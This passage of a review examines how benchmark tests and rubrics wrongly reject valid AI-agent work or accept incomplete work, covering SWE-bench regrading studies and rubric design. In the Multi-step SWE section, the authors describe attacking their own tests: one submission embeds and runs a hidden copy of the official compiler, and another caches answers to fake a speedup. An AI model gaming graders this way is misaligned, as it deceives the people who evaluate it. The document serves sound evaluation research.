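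The share of tasks with flawed tests doesn't show how many valid patches are rejected, since a flawed test may reject every valid patch or only an occasional one. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes this point about SWE-ABS, a project that added tougher tests to SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which its new tests were tied to the behaviour of the reference patch. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) counted patches directly by loosening strict tests and regrading existing work.

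In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, each task's contributor examined three runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and explained any failures, and a second team checked the explanations. Nine of the 168 runs (5.4%) had been wrongly marked as failures. The 168 include runs that passed, so this figure is lower than the share of failures that were mistaken and can't be compared with Dong's 10.7%, which uses a different denominator.

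Most of these audits examined only failures, so they could not find false acceptances. SWE-ABS suggests that there are many. After revising or removing faulty new tests, it found that the tougher set rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that the original tests had passed, or about 20%. Some of those rejections may be wrong, but SWE-bench Verified evidently accepts a good deal of incomplete work while also rejecting correct work. Its tests therefore need more than the loosening that audits of failures alone would suggest.

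### Trivial and inventive differences

Many of the rejected solutions are only trivially different, meaning that they use an ordinary method but have a name, message or format that the grader does not accept. Others are inventive and reach the result by a route that the task's author had not considered. One test for telling them apart is whether changing a label would make the solution pass. Renaming one function might be enough in the Pylint task, but no change of wording would have made the airline's script accept the upgraded booking.

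Throughout the audits, graders reject valid work over trivial differences. Gan and colleagues list strict formatting among the common causes of false rejection on WebArena-Lite. *SearchAuditor* (2026), an audit of agents that answer questions by searching, defines a false rejection as the rejection of an acceptable answer that differs from the reference only in an alias, a unit, rounding or formatting. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, an agent had to identify a mountain in a photograph and rename the file after it. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

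Tests also reject valid work during training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, describes a task in which a program's help message omits one option. A model judge wrote a patch that added the option, and the message then displayed correctly. The patch earned a reward of 0, as it would have for an agent in training, because the test required the function to return the message as text instead of printing it.

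Some rejected solutions do take an unexpected route. Dong and colleagues attribute the eight false rejections on OSWorld to scripts that missed alternative valid solutions, and the five on WebArena to string matching. By this account, different routes explain about half of the 16 false rejections, or roughly 5% of all the failures audited. These routes need not be very inventive. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, one agent was marked as failing a task from a similar set because it changed Chrome's language to Korean with typed commands instead of through the menus.

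None of the audits sorted valid solutions by method and compared how often each group failed, so none measures the bias against unconventional work. They measure how often graders reject valid work for any kind of difference, and inventive work accounts for only a small part of those rejections. Trivial differences are often easy to accommodate by stating the required name in the task or accepting several spellings. Neither change would help the agent that set Chrome to Korean, because the grading script recognised only one way of doing the task.

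## Experiments that loosen strict tests and regrade rejected work

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests from SWE-bench Verified and reran them on patches that had failed, to estimate how much valid work strict tests reject. They needed no new agent runs because teams on the benchmark's leaderboard publish their agents' patches.

Overly strict tests are harder to identify than lenient ones. One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is too lenient, but a patch that fails may itself be wrong, so showing that a test is too strict requires comparing it with the task description. Aggarwal and Hu used two model judges to make this comparison.

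### Would every reasonable fix pass?

The judges had to imagine competent developers who work on the project and have read the task description, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. They then had to decide whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass the tests. A fix counted only if a developer could plausibly write it from the description and it handled both the reported case and closely related inputs. The judges were instructed to mark a task as overspecified if any reasonable fix would fail, even if most developers would do what the tests expect.

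| Score | What the tests check | Would every reasonable fix pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour that the description states almost word for word | Yes |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error | Yes |
| 3 | Visible behaviour, but only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message or order | No |
| 4 | The inner workings of the fix, such as a private function or an arbitrary placeholder value | No |

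The scale covers only the tests that fail on the old code and pass after the original fix. It excludes regression tests, which check that existing features still work.

One example comes from Django's date picker for web forms. Slak, in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, reported that a user could crash the page by requesting a year too large for Python's date type, such as 1234567821345678. The report doesn't specify what the picker should return instead, but the hidden test requires exactly the text `0-0-0`. A fix that returned the submitted numbers would stop the crash but fail the test, even though it is arguably more conventional, because the picker already treats other invalid dates that way.

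### Two judges that had to agree

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each saw the description and the tests, but not the rest of the code or the reference solution. Each judge listed everything the tests require and marked each requirement as settled by the description, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, the judge described a reasonable fix that would violate it, or explained why there was none. The final score was the lower of the two judges' scores, so a task was flagged only if both gave it at least 3.

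Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks whose correct verdict was already known. They took 187 overspecified tasks from two human audits and 157 sound tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All three of OpenAI's reviewers had passed each sound task, and at least 90% of the top 30 agents had solved it, with patches that differed from one another. Aggarwal and Hu developed the instructions on 40% of all these tasks and then scored the other 206 once.

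| Who must flag the task | Overspecified tasks flagged (out of 112) | Sound tasks wrongly flagged (out of 94) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 100 (89%) | 4 (4%) |
| GPT alone | 105 (94%) | 17 (18%) |
| Both | 100 (89%) | 4 (4%) |

The two-judge rule removed most of GPT's false flags, but it gave the same result as using Claude alone. On the held-out tasks, GPT raised every flag that Claude raised, including the four wrong ones. Requiring agreement still makes sense when nobody knows in advance which judge flags too much.

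Those four mistakes may not all be mistakes. In each case, both judges named a specific choice that the tests require but the description leaves open, such as the order of a list after duplicates are removed. The tasks count as sound largely because nearly every top agent passes them. But if those agents all make the expected choice, the tests could still fail an unconventional solution that makes a different one.

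Aggarwal and Hu also checked whether seeing the reference solution would anchor the judges to it. On the 138 development tasks, the judges flagged 65 of the 75 overspecified tasks with the reference and 61 without it. They wrongly flagged three sound tasks with the reference and two without it. Adding the reference changed five verdicts, while running the original instructions a second time changed six. These results show no sign of anchoring, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. The judges agreed more often when they could see the reference. However, they were grading tests, and a reference might affect judges differently when they grade solutions.

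The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). Correcting for the measured error rates lowers the first figure only slightly, to (0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043) ≈ 22%. The Pro figure is less certain, because there was no set of Pro tasks known to be sound. The validation tasks were clear cases, so the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

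Like OpenAI's 30% figure for SWE-Bench Pro, the 23% figure overstates how many tasks penalise unusual designs, because it also counts tasks that test for features the description never mentions. For example, one flagged Django task asks for a fix to a template filter that joins text, but a test also requires that two delayed integers can be added together.

The top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The gap is about as wide among the easiest tasks, which reviewers thought would take under 15 minutes (41% against 93%). Strict tests would produce this gap, but flagged tasks may be hard for other reasons too. Regrading the failed patches is a more direct way to check whether strict tests are the cause.

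### From a flagged task to a regraded patch

Aggarwal and Hu collected the failed patches from the top 30 agents and dropped any that broke existing features, because those patches had problems other than a strict test. This left 2,186 patches on 108 of the flagged tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests of each task. While editing, it saw the task description, the tests, the reference solution and both judges' explanations, including the lines they blamed. It never saw an agent's patch, so it could not tailor a test to accept one. It was told to loosen only what the description leaves open and to decline if it thought the judges were wrong. For example, it might replace a check for an exact error message with a check for the type of error, or compare two lists without regard to order. It could not add, rename or delete tests.

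Each set of edited tests had to pass three checks:

1. At least one of the tests that the fix is supposed to satisfy still fails on the unfixed code.
2. The reference solution passes every test.
3. Patches that solved the task under the original tests still solve it.

If a check failed, the model received the output and could try again, for up to three attempts in total. It produced valid edits for 93 tasks, nearly always on the first attempt, and declined the other 15. Half of the edits changed 11 lines or fewer.

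Aggarwal and Hu reran the failed patches against the loosened tests, and 1,331 of the 2,186 passed them all (61%, 95% confidence interval 52% to 69%). They also reran the original tests, so that a patch that passed those on the rerun would not count as a gain. They counted patches on the 15 declined tasks as still failing.

Many of the recovered patches differ only trivially from the reference. In one Django task, a login form had lost its limit on username length. The original test required the program to store the limit as the number 255, but agents stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page. Of the 23 regraded patches for that task, 22 passed once the test checked the page instead.

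The whole study cost $138 in model calls, much less than OpenAI's audits by teams of engineers. At that price, it is practical to screen a new benchmark before release.

### What the controls show

A looser test lets more patches pass even if the original was fair, so the 61% needs a baseline. Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 417 failed patches from 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. When they told the editing model that the tests were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway, 120 of the patches (29%) passed. When they allowed the model to decline, it declined on all 79 tasks, so no patch's result changed.

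They also gave the free-to-decline instructions to the model for the flagged tasks, this time without the judges' explanations. The model loosened the tests of 82 of the 108 tasks, and 49% of the patches passed. The contrast between 49% and 0% is less decisive than it looks because the editing model was also one of the judges. When it left the unflagged tests alone, it was partly repeating its earlier judgment.

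The forced version is the more informative comparison because the model could not give that verdict. Its gap is 32 percentage points (confidence interval 14 to 50). Five tasks supplied 96 of the 120 patches that passed, and on the other 74 tasks only 8% of patches passed. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each of the five. In four of them, the original test had been fair, and loosening it let in incomplete work. The patches they read from those four tasks fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered.

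### Why the score gains are upper bounds

A newly passing patch meets every remaining requirement, but it may be wrong about behavior that the edited tests no longer check. The second and third checks catch edits that break a test or make it stricter. Only the first check limits how far a test can be loosened, and it requires only one test to fail on the unfixed code, so an edit that removed most of the requirements in a test suite could pass all three.

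Another Pylint task shows both the benefit and the danger of loosening a test. A user asked Pylint to stop keeping its data in `~/.pylint.d` and to follow a standard that would put it under `~/.local/share`. The project's developers chose the user's cache directory instead, and their test requires it. None of the top 30 agents passed the original test, and all 30 passed once Claude had loosened it. But the new test accepts almost any full path that mentions Pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the request supports. A narrower fix would accept only the two defensible locations, `~/.local/share` and the cache directory.

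| Where the patch stores the data | Valid? | Original test | Loosened test | Test that accepts only two places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `~/.pylint.d` (unfixed code) | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cache directory (reference) | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `~/.local/share/pylint` (as requested) | Yes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| `/tmp/pylint` | No | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Only a known wrong patch, like the one in the last row, shows which repair is sloppy and which is careful. Aggarwal and Hu's checks included no such patches.

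If every newly passing patch counted as a solution, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Under the forced control, each would gain two to six tasks. These gains are upper bounds for the regraded patches only, because some of those patches are surely wrong. Other correct patches may still be failing strict tests that the judges missed or that the editing model left unchanged.

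The same data allow a rough estimate of the false rejection rate. The 30 agents' scores add up to 11,162 solved tasks. If all of those solutions and all 1,331 newly passing patches were valid, the original tests would have rejected 1,331 of 12,493 valid patches, or about 11%. Assuming that all the accepted solutions were valid lowers this estimate, because some of them are wrong.

### The opposite error

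Loosening a test can never expose a wrong patch that already passes. Conversely, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that for a fixed set of patches, adding tests can shrink the set that passes but never enlarge it.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the lenient tests in SWE-bench Verified. A model first wrote tests for code that a fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then wrote subtly wrong versions of the reference solution that still passed, and added tests to catch them. These tougher tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that the original tests had passed.

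The two corrections change scores in opposite directions. The agent TRAE, running ByteDance's Doubao model, scores 78.8% on the original tests. It scores 62.2% on Yu's strengthened tests, and would score 87.8% if every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted. Neither team applied both corrections, so TRAE's real score could be well above or below the official one.

Some of the disagreement is about what a task requires. In one Django task, the program has to pass a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The reference solution converts the password to text first. Yu and colleagues added a test with a numeric password, and 25 patches that skipped the conversion failed. They call these patches wrong, but that is less clear when judged by Aggarwal and Hu's question, because Yu's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords,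 and a competent developer might well assume that a password is text.

Aggarwal and Hu made the opposite choice in a similar case. In another Django task, stored data must be displayed as valid JSON, a common text format, but the developers' test includes a value that cannot be stored as JSON. Claude deleted that case, judging that the issue did not require it, and all 20 regraded patches then passed. A team looking for lenient tests might have called the same patches incomplete. Both teams rely on their reading of the task description, and neither reading is always right.

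Yu and colleagues had told the model to remove any ties between its tests and the reference solution, but some remained in the 53 tasks that they later corrected. In one task, the reference solution shortened a displayed value to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit although the issue didn't specify one. Even after the corrections, these 53 tasks accounted for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. Excluding them gives a more cautious estimate of 1,683 rejections, or 15% of all the patches.

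Yu and colleagues also examined a sample of 100 rejected patches. On their conference slides, they attribute 46% to logic errors, 29% to incomplete fixes and the rest to mistakes over data types and boundary cases. Their breakdown has no category for valid patches that the new tests wrongly rejected, so we can't tell from the sample how often that happened. The patches labelled "incomplete" are the most likely to involve a hidden dispute over what the issue required.

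### Checking a repair in both directions

To check a repaired test properly, evaluators need valid patches that it should accept and wrong ones that it should reject. Yu and colleagues included both in their method. Three models voted on whether each altered version of the reference was equivalent to it. If an equivalent version failed the tests, a model loosened them, and if a wrong version passed, a model added a test to catch it. The votes matched human labels on 98 of 100 versions. The method's main weakness is that the equivalent versions can differ very little from the reference. In the example Yu and colleagues give, the only difference is a missing comment, and a test that accepts that version may still reject a valid patch with a different design.

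In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the valid versions more varied by rewriting each reference solution without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming functions, reordering independent statements or swapping one kind of loop for another. They kept a new test only if the reference and every rewrite passed it and at least one wrong version failed it. A model then removed any remaining tests that seemed tied to the reference. They found that 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified let at least one wrong version through, and their 1,014 new tests cut the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

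This procedure should catch a test that imports a function by a name the task never gave, because the test would fail when the function is renamed. It would not catch the date picker's test, which accepts only `0-0-0`, because every rewrite that preserves the reference's behaviour returns `0-0-0`. Finding that fault requires a valid solution that behaves differently from the reference.

Patches from real agents are a better source of such solutions. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks and checks whether a set of tests reproduces the bug, accepts the correct patches and rejects the incorrect ones. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the best set-up reproduced the bug on 59% of tasks but met all three conditions on only 9%.

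*SWEPatchTest* takes its labels from the official tests. If an official test wrongly rejects an unusual patch, the benchmark labels the patch incorrect, and a better test that accepts it loses credit. The benchmark can therefore reward new tests for repeating the error that Aggarwal and Hu were trying to remove.

Human labels avoid this circularity, but people often can't decide whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness* describes an earlier project, PatchDiff, whose researchers inspected 77 accepted patches that behaved differently from the reference. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and were uncertain about the other 51. Counting those 51 as either correct or incorrect could change both error rates a great deal. *Patch correctness* recommends reporting, for any repaired test, the share of wrong patches it catches, the share of valid patches it keeps and the number left undecided.

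### Revising tasks and testing through public interfaces

SWE-Bench Pro Verified (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026) repairs part of SWE-Bench Pro. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the team started with 119 public tasks that had drawn published complaints and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. Those tests required a specific string, type, order or way of handling a boundary case that the task description left open.

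Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 57 of those 75 tasks in their original form and 201 of the other 656 public tasks. At the false-flag rate measured on SWE-bench Verified, fewer than 30 of those 201 flags would be mistakes. That rate may not hold for Pro, but a revision that starts from complaints has probably missed many strict tests.

Benchmark builders can also avoid much of the problem when they write the tasks. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) present 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent keeps building on its own code. They base each instruction on material that predates the benchmark, such as a programming language's published specification, and base the hidden tests on the same material wherever possible. Like DeepSWE's tests, theirs check behaviour, and they use only the public interface named in the instruction, such as a command line,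 network protocol or file format. A few checks do read the source code, but only to enforce rules stated in the instruction, such as which programming language to use.

Tests that check only the output also accept correct output produced by illegitimate means. While developing the benchmark, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own tests. In a task to build a compiler for a data format, one attack hid a compressed copy of the official compiler inside the submission and ran it, which produced the correct output and passed the step. The benchmark now scans for copied code in every file the agent can write. In another task, to speed up an encryption library, a submission stored earlier answers and looked 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The tests now change the input on every timed call.

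Zeng and colleagues had expert engineers review every task twice, but they did not measure false rejections, and they acknowledge that some tests may still reject valid behaviour. Even a low rate would matter, because an agent solves a task only if it passes every step. For a task with the median eight steps, a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each valid step would cause about 8% of flawless attempts to fail (1 − 0.99⁸), and a 5% chance would cause about 34% to fail. Of the 69 tasks, 38 went unsolved by all nine models they tested, and those tasks are the first place to look for overly strict tests.

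## Comparisons of rubrics that score the result apart from the method

Tests that use only a public interface can be fair to unusual designs, but they need output that a program can check, which rules out work like a legal memo or an open-ended analysis of sales figures. Evaluators usually give that kind of work to a judge with a rubric, and an unfamiliar solution's score then depends largely on the wording of the criteria.

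### How a rubric comes to reward convention

Rubric authors often start from one worked answer and turn its features into criteria. If that answer used regression to find what drives sales, "runs a regression" easily becomes a criterion, even though the task asked only for the drivers. An agent that finds them another way loses the points. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion unfair if attempts that do what the task intends still fail it. The fault shows up only when a valid attempt fails the criterion, so reading the rubric won't reveal it.

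Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics that grade the final output from rubrics that grade the steps leading to it, which are meant to catch right answers reached by bad reasoning. But a list of steps describes only one method, so an agent whose method doesn't need a step is scored the same as an agent that forgot it. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, argue that no rubric written once can anticipate all the ways a long run might succeed or fail.

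A single mark for "quality" lets the judge deduct points for an odd method without saying so. Splitting the mark into parts helps only if the judge scores each part separately. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known weaknesses of rubrics the halo effect, where a judge's overall impression of the work influences the marks for individual criteria.

### One task under two rubrics

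Hasanbeig and colleagues use an invented request in which a user supplies a sales workbook and asks the agent to add a Total column to the Q3 sheet and leave the other sheets unchanged. Suppose columns B to D hold the figures for July, August and September, and the reference solution puts `=SUM(B2:D2)` in the first data row and a matching formula in each row below.

The first rubric merges everything into a score out of 10, with a pass mark of 6. The attempts and points are hypothetical.

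| Attempt | Correct totals (4) | SUM in each row, like the reference (3) | Professional quality (3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `=SUM(B2:D2)` and so on down the column | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10, pass |
| One formula, `=B2:B40+C2:C40+D2:D40`, that fills the column | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5, fail |
| `=SUM(B2:C2)` and so on, which leaves out September | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6, pass |
| Correct SUM formulas, but a column deleted from the Q2 sheet | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9, pass |

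Three of the first rubric's four verdicts are wrong. Correct totals earn only four of its ten points, and the other six are enough to pass an attempt with every total wrong. The second rubric scores the same attempts on three separate questions, and a pass requires a yes to the first two. The judge records the answer to the third, on conventionality, but it can't change the verdict.

| Attempt | Totals correct? | Other sheets unchanged? | Conventionality (0–3) | Verdict |
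|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM in each row | Yes | Yes | 3 | Pass |
| One formula for the column | Yes | Yes | 1 | Pass |
| September left out | No | Yes | 3 | Fail |
| Column deleted from Q2 | Yes | No | 3 | Fail |

Requirements that nobody stated are harder to handle. Suppose a fifth agent calculates the right totals but pastes them in as plain numbers, so they are correct only until someone revises a July figure. Hasanbeig and colleagues think the user plainly wants totals that update, and they fault any rubric without a criterion for it. That seems right for a Total column, but the same reasoning can justify demanding almost anything the reference does, which is how hidden software tests came to require features that the task never mentioned. Separating the scores at least forces the rubric's author to decide openly whether updating totals are part of being correct or just good practice.

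### Methods that the rubric's author did not list

A rubric can keep its required steps and still allow different methods by listing several routes. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) does this for a benchmark of 210 data tasks, 100 of which ask an open-ended question about a business's data. The rubric divides each question into smaller requirements, and a requirement can have several "paths", each with its own criteria. The judge picks the path that best fits the agent's answer and applies only its criteria. On average, a question has 5.7 requirements and 12.7 paths, or just over two paths per requirement.

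In the sample rubric, an agent must compare a company's penetration of different regional markets. One path measures penetration by sales, with an expected average of about 29.72% for consumers in the West. Another measures it by number of orders. An agent that counted customers would match neither path, and its percentages could be right without matching any expected figure.

Under its instructions, the judge scores fixed criteria directly. When a criterion has several paths and none clearly fits, the judge must use its own expertise to decide whether the answer meets the requirement's goal, and can award up to the maximum available on the listed paths. The cap seems reasonable, since a valid unlisted method can still earn full marks but can't outscore the methods the author knew about.

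DAComp's appendix on unanticipated solutions explains how the judge should assess accuracy. If a question has one right number, the rubric gives it. If the calculation is well defined but has several equivalent forms, the rubric outlines the steps. For the most open questions, the judge checks whether the method suits the goal, whether the agent carried it out correctly and whether the conclusions follow. In the appendix's example, the task is to find the key drivers of an outcome. The rubric lists regression, but an agent might instead train a model made of many small decision trees and use SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The three checks work equally well for either method, and they are the closest DAComp comes to scoring correctness without relying on convention. According to Lei and colleagues, though, most criteria use a fixed number or an outlined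 calculation.

Other instructions discourage credit for unlisted methods. The guide for rubric authors directly contradicts the appendix by stating that output matching no valid path "will naturally receive no score". The prompt that tells the judge to assess unlisted methods also tells it to give 0 if it has "any hesitation on any point". This rule indirectly disadvantages those methods, because a judge is most likely to hesitate over a method that nobody has described to it. If a judge hesitated over 5% of the criteria for a listed method and 25% for an unlisted one, two flawless answers would score 95% and 75%.

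It is also unclear how often the fallback applies. Lei and colleagues print it in the prompt for 30 tasks in which the agent plans a database project. The prompt they print for the open-ended analysis tasks calls only for a check of whether the answer meets one given criterion, and has no instruction for handling an unlisted method.

To validate the paths, Lei and colleagues sampled answers from five language models and found that the listed paths covered every strategy. This is reassuring about those five models, but the check produced no unlisted method for the fallback to grade. In a larger study, people applied the rubrics to 300 responses, covering more than 7,000 criteria. The model judge's agreement with them was 0.834, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.906 between people. High agreement doesn't show that the rubrics are fair, because the people and the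 judge used the same ones and would both have marked down a valid method that the rubric's author had left out. Lei and colleagues did not test the fallback separately, so nobody knows how many valid analyses it credits or how many unsound ones it accepts.

### Criteria drawn from different attempts

Looking at real attempts saves rubric writers from having to imagine every valid method. RubricCraft, a system developed at Microsoft and published in October 2026, starts with a draft rubric and one or more attempts at the task. A model grades each attempt and cites its evidence. A second model looks for criteria that penalise valid work, and for differences between attempts that no criterion covers. A third model rewrites the faulty criteria, and the cycle repeats until the rubric passes its checks.

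Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of business spreadsheet work. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 each attempted every task, producing 777 workbooks. The same model judge graded the workbooks with RubricCraft's rubrics and with plain rubrics that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the task and the starting workbook. The benchmark's reference workbooks served as the standard of correctness.

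| Type of mistake | RubricCraft | Plain rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a wrong workbook (fewer than 80% of target cells match; 312 workbooks) | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Failed a workbook that the benchmark's script accepts (190 workbooks) | 0% | 2.6% |
| Failed a nearly complete workbook (at least 95% of target cells match; 331 workbooks) | 2.4% | 6.6% |

RubricCraft's rubrics passed about 41 fewer wrong workbooks and failed five fewer accepted ones. A change to a grader rarely reduces both kinds of error, but the comparison doesn't show that repairing the criteria caused the improvement.

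RubricCraft's rubric writer was shown how the reference workbook differed from the starting one and given more detailed instructions, while the plain rubric's writer got neither. RubricCraft's first drafts did about as well as its repaired rubrics. When the judge graded GPT-6 Astra's workbooks on 242 tasks three times, it passed 32.7% of the wrong workbooks with the drafts, 32.1% with the repaired rubrics and 47.3% with the plain ones. The repairs in this version used only GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, so the headline result barely tests the idea of comparing different attempts.

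The script accepts a workbook only if every target cell matches the reference, so all 190 accepted workbooks had the expected result. The rubrics' perfect record on them therefore doesn't show how the rubrics treat valid work with a different result.

In one case, an agent had to check a workbook for a leveraged buyout (a company purchase funded mostly by debt) and fix errors, including "hardcoded values that should be formulas". It replaced the typed interest rate 0.053 with a link to a cell that adds 0.018 and 0.035. The benchmark's script marked this as damage to a cell that should not have changed. The workbook got full marks under RubricCraft's rubric, which accepted equivalent links. It got 2.3 out of 4 under the plain rubric because of other alleged gaps. The script was wrong about that cell, but it also flagged 45 others, so the case doesn't prove that the whole workbook deserved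 to pass.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also ran a version that compared attempts by all three models, and it repaired 29 of the 259 rubrics. AI agents then audited 19 repairs to rubrics that the single-model version had not changed. The agents judged 11 repairs to be improvements, 4 to be regressions and 4 to be neutral. They also found errors in the reference workbook on 11 of the 19 tasks. This matters because a rubric copied from a faulty reference will fail correct work even if its criteria are carefully worded.

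However, the repairs raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's "wrong" workbooks that passed on these tasks from 11% to 61%. Only 19 workbooks are involved, and the reference was probably wrong about some of them. But at least one repair made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. When several models agree with each other but not with the rubric, either the rubric is unfair or the models share an error, and the number of models that agree doesn't show which. The repairs also had to fit the same attempts that the judge later graded, and no person checked the audit. Four regressions in 19 is too many for an unsupervised procedure, although an expert could easily have reviewed all 29 repairs.

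### Criteria that any correct patch can meet

Programming tasks allow a more direct check, because rubric scores can be compared with test results. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, wrote rubrics for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their team works at Faros AI. For each task, an agent explores the code as it stood before the fix and writes criteria that any correct implementation should be able to meet. It never sees the reference patch, only the number of lines that patch changed, which sets the length of the rubric. A separate judge reads each candidate patch without running it and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is

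S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is a criterion's weight, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. The judge doesn't see the weights, so they can't influence its verdicts.

A rubric can give credit to patches that a hidden test rejects. The hidden test for Django's date picker accepts only the text `0-0-0`, and all 15 agents' patches failed it. Thirteen of them handled the error through the existing code for malformed dates. Nine of those 13 changed only the relevant file, and each of the nine scored a perfect 1.0 on the rubric.

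Across the 400 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, a patch that passed the tests outscored one that failed them 82.6% of the time on average, with ties counted as half. The figure was 87.2% for passing patches that resembled the reference and 76.3% for those written differently. So even with criteria meant to suit any correct implementation, valid work is harder to tell from failed work when it departs from the reference. This is consistent with the bias but doesn't measure it directly, because the bias is defined as a difference in false rejection rates and Gerek and colleagues set no pass mark.

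The two groups' scores differed most on criteria about which files and functions a patch changes. The reference patches also scored lowest on these criteria, and averaged only 0.814 overall. Some of the criteria probably require things that the task doesn't.

Dropping the file criteria would discard useful evidence, though. Used alone, they rank passing patches above failing ones 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the criteria about doing what the task asks (76.6%). The location of a patch's changes helps predict whether it works, or at least whether it will pass tests written alongside the reference. A judge that can't run the code therefore has some reason to consider location, but doing so lowers the scores of valid patches that make their changes in unexpected places. Reporting the file score separately would keep the information without lowering those patches' correctness scores.

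A judge that reads code without running it can also give broken code a high score. One patch to Astropy, an astronomy library, scored 0.943 even though a badly formed line stopped the program from loading. Of the failing patches, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one. These aren't error rates, because the tests are sometimes wrong too, but some of the disagreements are clearly errors by the judge. Four patches to one Django task changed only one setting, all with the same effect, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

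### Qualities that no criterion names

All these rubrics assume that someone can write down what makes work good. Yang and colleagues tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or planning questions for jurors. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three documents, varying the instructions about depth, precision, nuance and similar traits to aim for three levels of quality. On some tasks, a lawyer scored the documents with a rubric written by legal experts, while on others the lawyer compared them in pairs and chose the better one.

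Direct comparison recovered the intended order more often than rubric scoring did, and took less time. The higher-quality document came out ahead in 66.9% of comparisons and 54.2% of the time with rubric scores, where chance is 50%. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score. After pooling the judgments on each task, the average correlation with the intended ranking was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. These correlations overstate the difference for any single judgment. Each task has only three levels to rank, so swapping two neighbours cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

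The rubrics did poorly mainly because a better and a worse document earned the same points on about three-quarters of the criteria. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers recognise strengths, such as persuasiveness, that are hard to list in advance. An unconventional legal argument might have such strengths.

But much of the lawyers' preference may have been for length. The better documents were usually longer, and when Yang and colleagues reversed this in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the advantage over chance. If that share held throughout, about 6 of the 16.9 points would remain, not far above the rubric's 4.2. This could discount too much of the lawyers' preference, since thorough legal work often has to be longer.

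Even without the problem of length, the experiment wouldn't show that direct comparison is fair to unfamiliar methods, because none of the documents was unconventional by design. A preference combines all of a lawyer's judgments into one choice, so the lawyer can reject an argument for being odd without recording that reason. It also doesn't show whether the better document is good enough to pass. Comparison might work better as a check on a rubric. If experts repeatedly prefer a document that scored badly, the rubric is probably missing something.

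### The case for scoring convention

Convention has practical value when other people have to use or maintain the work. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* gives an example. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' tests on 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none of those four was ready to merge.

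The staff scored each submission for five kinds of failure. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar checks, and two had other faults in code quality. Only one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission acceptable, compared with about 1.3 hours for the original developers to do one of the tasks. A single verdict of "not mergeable" would have hidden the difference between these submissions and ones that didn't function at all.

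Four submissions is a very small sample, and METR's staff did not maintain the projects. They also estimated repair times by comparing each submission with the original developer's version, which may have made departures from it look like faults. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is stronger on all these points. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after the study adjusted for their inconsistency.

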